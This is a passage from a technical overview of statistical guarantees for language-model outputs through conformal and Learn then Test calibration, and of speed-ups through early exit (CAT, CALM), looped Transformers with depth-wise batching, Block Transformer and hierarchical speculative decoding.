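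Quach and colleagues set the three thresholds with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which Schuster did not co-author. The procedure starts with a list of possible settings, here combinations of the three thresholds. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate is above the limit ε. The procedure then computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors in the calibration data if the true rate were exactly ε. A small p-value is evidence that the setting keeps the error rate within the limit.

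Testing many settings increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. One solution is to rank the settings by promise, using separate data, and test them in that order until one fails. The probability that any unsafe setting passes is then at most δ, which the user also chooses. Any setting that passes can be used, so Quach and colleagues chose the one that best balanced small sets with few unnecessary samples. The procedure doesn't require a monotone loss, and it can handle several thresholds at once. Schuster and Fisch also used it to decide when a model can stop computing early.

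This guarantee is stricter than that of split conformal prediction, which averages over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. Here, with probability 1 − δ, the calibration set yields thresholds that keep the error rate within ε. The choice of thresholds must therefore be more conservative. With 99 examples, a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, a setting passes with at most four misses (a p-value of about 0.025), since five would give a p-value of about 0.06. Split conformal prediction allows nine.

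The team tested the method on three tasks, each with its own automatic definition of an acceptable answer:

| Task | Language model | Acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports | An image model combined with GPT-2 small | It matches a radiologist's report on 14 automatically assigned labels |
| Summarising news articles | T5-XL | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
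| Answering trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters |

With δ at 0.05, the average error over 100 trials never exceeded the chosen limit on any task. For trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large, on average over a range of error limits, as those from a rule that took a fixed number of samples. For the longer texts, the fixed rule gave sets comparable in size, but stopping on the best quality score generally avoided more unnecessary samples.

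A set that contains one good report may still contain several bad ones, and the reader doesn't know which is which. The team added a method that highlights individual sentences, calibrated so that all the highlighted sentences are correct with a chosen probability. For news summaries, they scored sentences with an NLI model trained on six datasets, including FEVER and VitaminC. At the same error limit, these scores recovered more of the human summary than scores based on the language model's own probabilities.

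### Limits of the guarantees

The error limit applies to questions on average, not to each one. If 80% of questions are easy and the sets always contain a correct answer to them, the sets can fail on half of the hard questions and still reach 90% overall. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input. Lowering δ doesn't help, since it only protects against an unlucky calibration set. A partial solution is to calibrate each group separately, as Fisch and colleagues did for each class in the few-shot paper's classification tasks. Every group then needs enough calibration examples, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter.

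Exchangeability is also easy to lose, for example if users start asking different kinds of questions after calibration. Quach and colleagues assume independent prompts from one fixed distribution, and so exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against cleaning the calibration data by removing examples that the model got wrong, because the remaining ones are no longer comparable with new inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes in a known way, by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. In practice the change usually has to be estimated, and they left a full study of that case to future work.

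The guarantee also depends on the test used to decide which outputs are acceptable. In one of Quach and colleagues' X-ray examples, the method stopped at a report that placed scarring in the right lung when it was in the left. The automatic test accepted this report because its 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. The reported X-ray error rates are therefore based on agreement on these labels, and a radiologist might reject more of the reports.

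Quach and colleagues prove that if a test never accepts a bad answer, the guarantee also holds for the true standard, even when the test is too strict. However, an overly strict test leads to larger sets. In one news example, the method drew 19 summaries and kept eight before it reached one that passed. According to that summary, part of a boat found off Oregon was probably debris from the 2011 tsunami in Japan and posed little threat to the environment. The first summary had nearly the same content in a different order, but it failed because the test compares wording. Human judges would be more reliable, but they are expensive, and the calibration data requires many judgements.

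Sampling also limits how low the error rate can go. If a model produces no acceptable answer in 20 attempts for a quarter of the questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the error rate below 25%. The method then reports that it found no valid setting. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) uses calibration data to find the lowest error limit that a given number of samples allows, so that users don't set one that can't be met. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the corresponding upper bound on coverage the "matchability ceiling". A better model or more samples can raise it.

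Sampling also works poorly for some tasks. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) adapted Conformal Language Modeling to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and did not obtain valid sets. This is a weak objection because Quach and colleagues designed the method for open-ended text, and ordinary conformal prediction can score all four options. But even sets built by scoring every option can be too large to be useful. With a 5% error limit, the 2026 paper's own method returned an average of 3.7 of the four options for questions on computer security.

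Many users want one answer rather than a set. Other researchers have therefore used conformal methods to delete doubtful claims from a single response until the risk of a remaining error is low enough. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that deleting claims can leave a text incoherent or incomplete, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones, as in a mathematical solution. They keep or reject whole responses instead. A second language model scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct, and the method multiplies the scores, so five claims with scores of 0.95 give a product of about 0.77. The method samples only from responses whose product is above a calibrated threshold.

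Emmenegger and colleagues use a loss that is not monotone, because a higher threshold may remove a correct response and leave a wrong one, so they adjust it in a similar way to Angelopoulos and colleagues. They also allow the model to decline to answer, which does not count as an error. A system could therefore meet any error limit by always declining, and the guarantee does not cover how useful the answers are. They measured usefulness separately, on biographies and mathematics problems, and their method's responses were more useful than those of a method that deletes claims, at the same error limits.

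## Spending less computation on easy inputs

A calibrated threshold can also control when a model stops computing. A Transformer's prediction often stops changing well before the last layer, so a model with early exit stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction looks reliable. Schuster and Adam Fisch developed early-exit methods that let users choose in advance how often the early prediction may differ from the full model's. Earlier methods stopped when the top label's probability passed a fixed value, which did not give users this control.

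### Confident Adaptive Transformers

The 2021 paper on Confident Adaptive Transformers starts from a trained classifier with 24 layers and leaves its weights unchanged. After every layer but the last, Schuster and colleagues added two small networks. One predicts a label from the vector at that layer. The other, the meta classifier, scores how likely this label is to match the full model's. Its inputs include the vector, the labels predicted at earlier layers and the gap between the two highest probabilities. The model stops at the first layer where the score is above a threshold, which the team set in three steps:

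1. Run each calibration example through all the layers and find those whose label differs from the final one.
2. Record the highest meta classifier score among these layers.
3. Choose a threshold that at most a share ε of the recorded scores exceed, with the same allowance for the new example as in split conformal prediction.

Suppose the labels at layers 2, 3 and 6 differ from the final label, with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The recorded score is 0.6, because a threshold of 0.6 or more prevents an exit at any of the three. For a new input, the early label then matches the full model's with probability at least 1 − ε. The team also tried a separate threshold for each layer, but this divided the permitted error among 23 layers, which made each threshold very strict. On film reviews with a 10% error limit, the model used an average of 14.9 layers with separate thresholds and 9.0 with the shared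 one.

The calibration examples need no labels, since the full model supplies the answers. For the same reason, the guarantee covers agreement with the full model and not truth. On VitaminC, the full model was right 90.6% of the time, and an early exit that agrees with it repeats its mistakes. With a 10% limit, accuracy could fall to 80.6% if every disagreement were on a claim the full model gets right. The paper gives a slightly higher minimum, 81.6%, which holds only if disagreements are no more common on those claims than on others. The measured accuracy was well above both:

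| Task (10% limit) | Average layers, of 24 | Agreement with full model | Accuracy, early exit | Accuracy, full model | Time, relative to full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 9.0 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 55% |
| Topics of news articles | 8.4 | 94.3% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 51% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 15.3 | 93.8% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 87% |

Fact verification needed the most layers, probably because a small change of wording in VitaminC can reverse the label. On the other two tasks, the method skipped more than 60% of the layers but saved only about half the time, because the two added networks took 0.31 milliseconds on top of the 0.85 for each layer. Schuster and colleagues estimated that running these networks at the same time as the next layer would raise the speed-up from about 1.8 to 2.7 times.

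### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

When a language model writes, a poor early exit on one token can affect the rest of the text. Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM), from 2022, deals with this problem. Schuster and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a token can stop at a given layer:

- the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- the similarity between the vectors from this layer and the previous one, since a vector that has stopped changing may have settled
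- a small trained classifier that predicts whether the top token already matches the full model's.

The probability gap needed the fewest layers, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to score all 32,128 tokens in its vocabulary after each layer. In one summarisation setting, this more than doubled the arithmetic per token. Generation was still 1.4 times as fast, because the next layer can start while the check is running.

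Early exit also leaves later tokens without some of the vectors they need. Attention in each layer uses earlier tokens' vectors from the layer below, and a token that stopped after layer 3 has none from the higher layers. CALM fills the gap by copying the token's last vector to those layers. To test the effect of copying, the team stopped each token at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's, so that only the copying could change the output. The model used an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers, and its ROUGE-L score on news summaries barely changed (38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model). A real system can't use this rule, called an *oracle*, because it requires the final layer's answer. Each layer uses its own weights to convert the vectors into the "keys" and "values" that attention uses. When the team copied these instead of the vector, the score fell to 23.02.

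An early mistake does more harm than a late one because more tokens follow it. CALM therefore lowers the confidence threshold as the text goes on. For token *t* of an output with at most *N* tokens, the threshold is

0.9λ + 0.1*e*^(−τ*t*/*N*)

where λ sets the overall level and τ how quickly it falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold is 0.82 at the start, 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end. A single threshold for all tokens gave poor control on summaries, where a small reduction could lower the similarity to the full model's output by more than 10 points.

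### A limit on the whole output

Two outputs can differ in their tokens and still say the same thing, for example if one calls a concert "long and wonderful" and the other "wonderful and long". CALM therefore limits the difference between whole outputs:

P( E[*D*(*Y*_early, *Y*_full)] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

*D* measures the difference between the early-exit output and the full model's on a scale from 0 to 1. E is its average over new prompts, ε is the user's limit, and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set, which was 5% in the experiments. (The paper uses ε and δ the other way round.)

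The system chooses λ with the Learn then Test procedure described earlier. It tests values from strict to loose, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last value that passed. If none passes, it runs every layer. When the average difference *D̂* on *n* calibration prompts is below the limit ε, a simple p-value is exp(−2*n*(ε − *D̂*)²). With 500 prompts and a limit of 0.1, an average difference of 0.04 gives a p-value of 0.027, which passes at the 5% level. An average of 0.05 gives 0.082, which fails. The team used a tighter bound that allows somewhat lower thresholds.

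If human-written reference answers are available, CALM can instead score both outputs against them and limit how far the early output's score falls below the full output's. This allows harmless differences in wording. Both limits are relative to the full model, so neither corrects a poor summary from that model.

The 2022 experiments used T5, a Transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each with 8 layers. These are the results for the probability gap:

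| Task | Average output length | Difference limit 0.1: decoder layers, speed-up | Quality-loss limit 0.05: decoder layers, speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 82 tokens | 5.73, 1.4× | 1.73, 3.5× |
| Translating English to French | 39 tokens | 3.35, 2.0× | 1.96, 2.7× |
| Answering questions about a passage | 5 tokens | 1.65, 1.6× | 1.65, 1.6× |

### From layers to time

In a simplified example, a 12-layer model writes ten tokens. Without early exit, this takes 120 layer passes. If seven tokens stop after layer 3 and the other three use all 12 layers, it takes 7 × 3 + 3 × 12 = 57 passes. If layer passes accounted for all the running time, the model would be about 2.1 times as fast (120/57).

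The real gain is smaller because other work remains. With a check after every layer except the last, these ten tokens need 54 confidence checks. The seven early tokens also skip nine layers each, so the model must compute 63 sets of keys and values from copied vectors, though it can do many of these at once. Reading the input takes as long as before. If fixed work like this made up a quarter of the original time, the new time would be 25% + 75% × 57/120, or about 61%, and the speed-up would fall to 1.65. Question answering gained so little in the experiments because its answers averaged only five tokens, so the encoder, which reads the input, accounted for much of the time.

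### Batches and looped models

Schuster and colleagues timed CALM on one request at a time. Servers usually process requests in batches, because loading a model's weights from memory can take much longer than the arithmetic for one token. In a batch, a token that stops after layer 3 has to wait for one that continues to layer 12. A new token can't take its place, because it has to start with the weights of layer 1 while the others are using those of layer 4. Bae (2025) warns in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* that early exit can therefore reduce throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second.

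One approach is to reuse the same weights at different depths. In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024) converted ordinary models into ones that run a single block of layers several times. Sangmin Bae led the work during an internship at Google DeepMind, and Schuster was the corresponding author. The team reduced the 18 layers of Google's Gemma 2B to a block of nine that runs twice, which halved its parameters from 1.98 billion to 0.99 billion, not counting the word vectors.

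Each shared layer now has to replace two original layers, so the "relaxed" version adds a small correction for each pass, changing a shared weight matrix *W*′ to *W*′ + *BA*. *B* and *A* are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than *W*′. Their starting values approximate the difference between the original layer's weights and the shared ones, and wider matrices bring the model closer to the original. With the widest corrections, the model had 1.60 billion parameters and averaged 58.4% on seven tests after training on another 60 billion tokens. Training on the same number of extra tokens lowered the full-size Gemma's score from 61.7% to 58.6%, so the small gap between the two models overstates how much of the original performance the smaller one kept.

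A server can process tokens on their first and second passes in the same batch, and immediately replace any token that exits. Bae and colleagues called this *continuous depth-wise batching*. They measured accuracy on real models, but projected the speed-ups by combining measured times per token with a simulation in which an oracle chose every exit. The 0.99-billion-parameter version had a projected throughput 2.66 times that of ordinary Gemma, and 1.88 times that of Gemma using an existing method that replaces finished requests without waiting for the rest of the batch. Against Gemma using that method, the more accurate 1.60-billion-parameter version had only 1.13 times the throughput.

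*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains looped models from scratch, along with small routers that set how many passes each token gets. In the most accurate design, a router scores the tokens before each pass and the highest-scoring ones continue. With three passes, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the last. Attention in each pass uses only the tokens that take it, so the model has no missing states to fill in. During training, the router ranks each token against later ones, which don't exist yet during generation. An extra training objective therefore trains the router to identify the selected tokens without that information.

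The team tested four sizes, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters before sharing. At the 360-million size, a two-pass model with 167 million parameters averaged 43.1% on six tests, compared with 42.3% for an ordinary model with 315 million parameters and the same training computation (both counts exclude word vectors). At the smallest size, the looped design did worse than the ordinary one. The team measured throughput rather than simulating it, and the gain reached 2.06 times at the 360-million size with four passes, with some loss of quality. Schuster and Fisch are co-authors, but according to a footnote, the Google advisers did not direct or take part in experiments on Llama, the architecture all these models are based on.

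Neither paper includes CALM's statistical guarantee in its methods or main experiments. The 2024 paper treats a practical exit rule as out of scope. In Mixture-of-Recursions, the routers are part of the model from the start, so there is no separate full model to compare it with. CALM's calibration could in principle work on a looped model that exits at a confidence threshold, because it only needs to compare outputs at each threshold with those at full depth. For a Gemma model converted to a looped one, the calibration would limit how much the outputs differ from those of the looped model at full depth, but they could differ more from the original Gemma's.

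### Looped models in 2026

Another group, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), ran the first complete test of depth-wise batching in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*. They point out that the 2024 gains were simulated and that the 2025 measurements left out reading the prompt, scheduling, and updating the stored keys and values. Their system includes all three steps. Because a token's exit decision is only available at the end of a loop, the processor would have to wait while the system assembled the next batch. To avoid this delay, they made each decision take effect one loop later, which gave the system time to prepare and did not reduce accuracy.

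They tested two looped models on a single H100 processor, replaying exit decisions they had already recorded. Ouro 1.4B, which runs up to four loops, produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did when running every loop with standard batching. Huginn 3.5B, which runs up to 16 loops, produced 1.30 to 1.37 times as many. These speedups are well below the highest earlier figures, though the models and comparisons differ.

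The batching system achieved 96 to 99% of the estimated maximum speed-up on Ouro, so improving it further would gain little there. That maximum depends on how early tokens exit. A four-loop model that averages 2.5 loops can be at most 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as fast, and less if prompts are long, since early exit doesn't shorten the time needed to process them. Larger gains therefore require models that exit sooner without losing accuracy. Schwethelm and colleagues also recommend keeping few layers outside the loop, because these run for every token, however early it exits. In Huginn, half of the distinct layers are outside the loop.

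Looping alone doesn't make early exit possible. According to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), Ouro and Nanbeige are the only publicly available looped models competitive with ordinary ones. Ouro's learned gates estimate after each loop whether a token should stop. Nanbeige-4.2-3B has no gates and always runs two loops. When the researchers stopped it after one, its text became degenerate and its performance fell to zero.

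### Other routes to faster generation

Schuster also contributed to two methods that do not depend on finding easy tokens. *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reduced the time spent fetching the keys and values of earlier tokens from memory. The model groups tokens into blocks, usually of four. Its lower layers apply attention between blocks, and its upper layers generate each token using only that token's block and a summary of the preceding blocks. Its throughput was 10 to 20 times that of ordinary models of equal quality, but it needed two to three times as many parameters. The largest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model with 410 million and generated about 25,700 tokens per second, compared with 2,100 for the ordinary model.

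*Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (Mohri, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. If the small model gave a drafted token a probability of 0.5 and the large one gives it 0.4, the large model accepts it 80% of the time. After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the small model did. The output then has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, whereas CALM only limits the average difference. The paper adds intermediate checkers. In a 40-layer model, for example, an early exit at layer 7 drafted two tokens at a time, layer 18 checked them until it had at least six, and the full model then checked those. This was 1.41 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 1.20 times for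 the best single drafter. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was not originally trained for early exit, the speed-up over ordinary generation was only 1.06 to 1.15 times.
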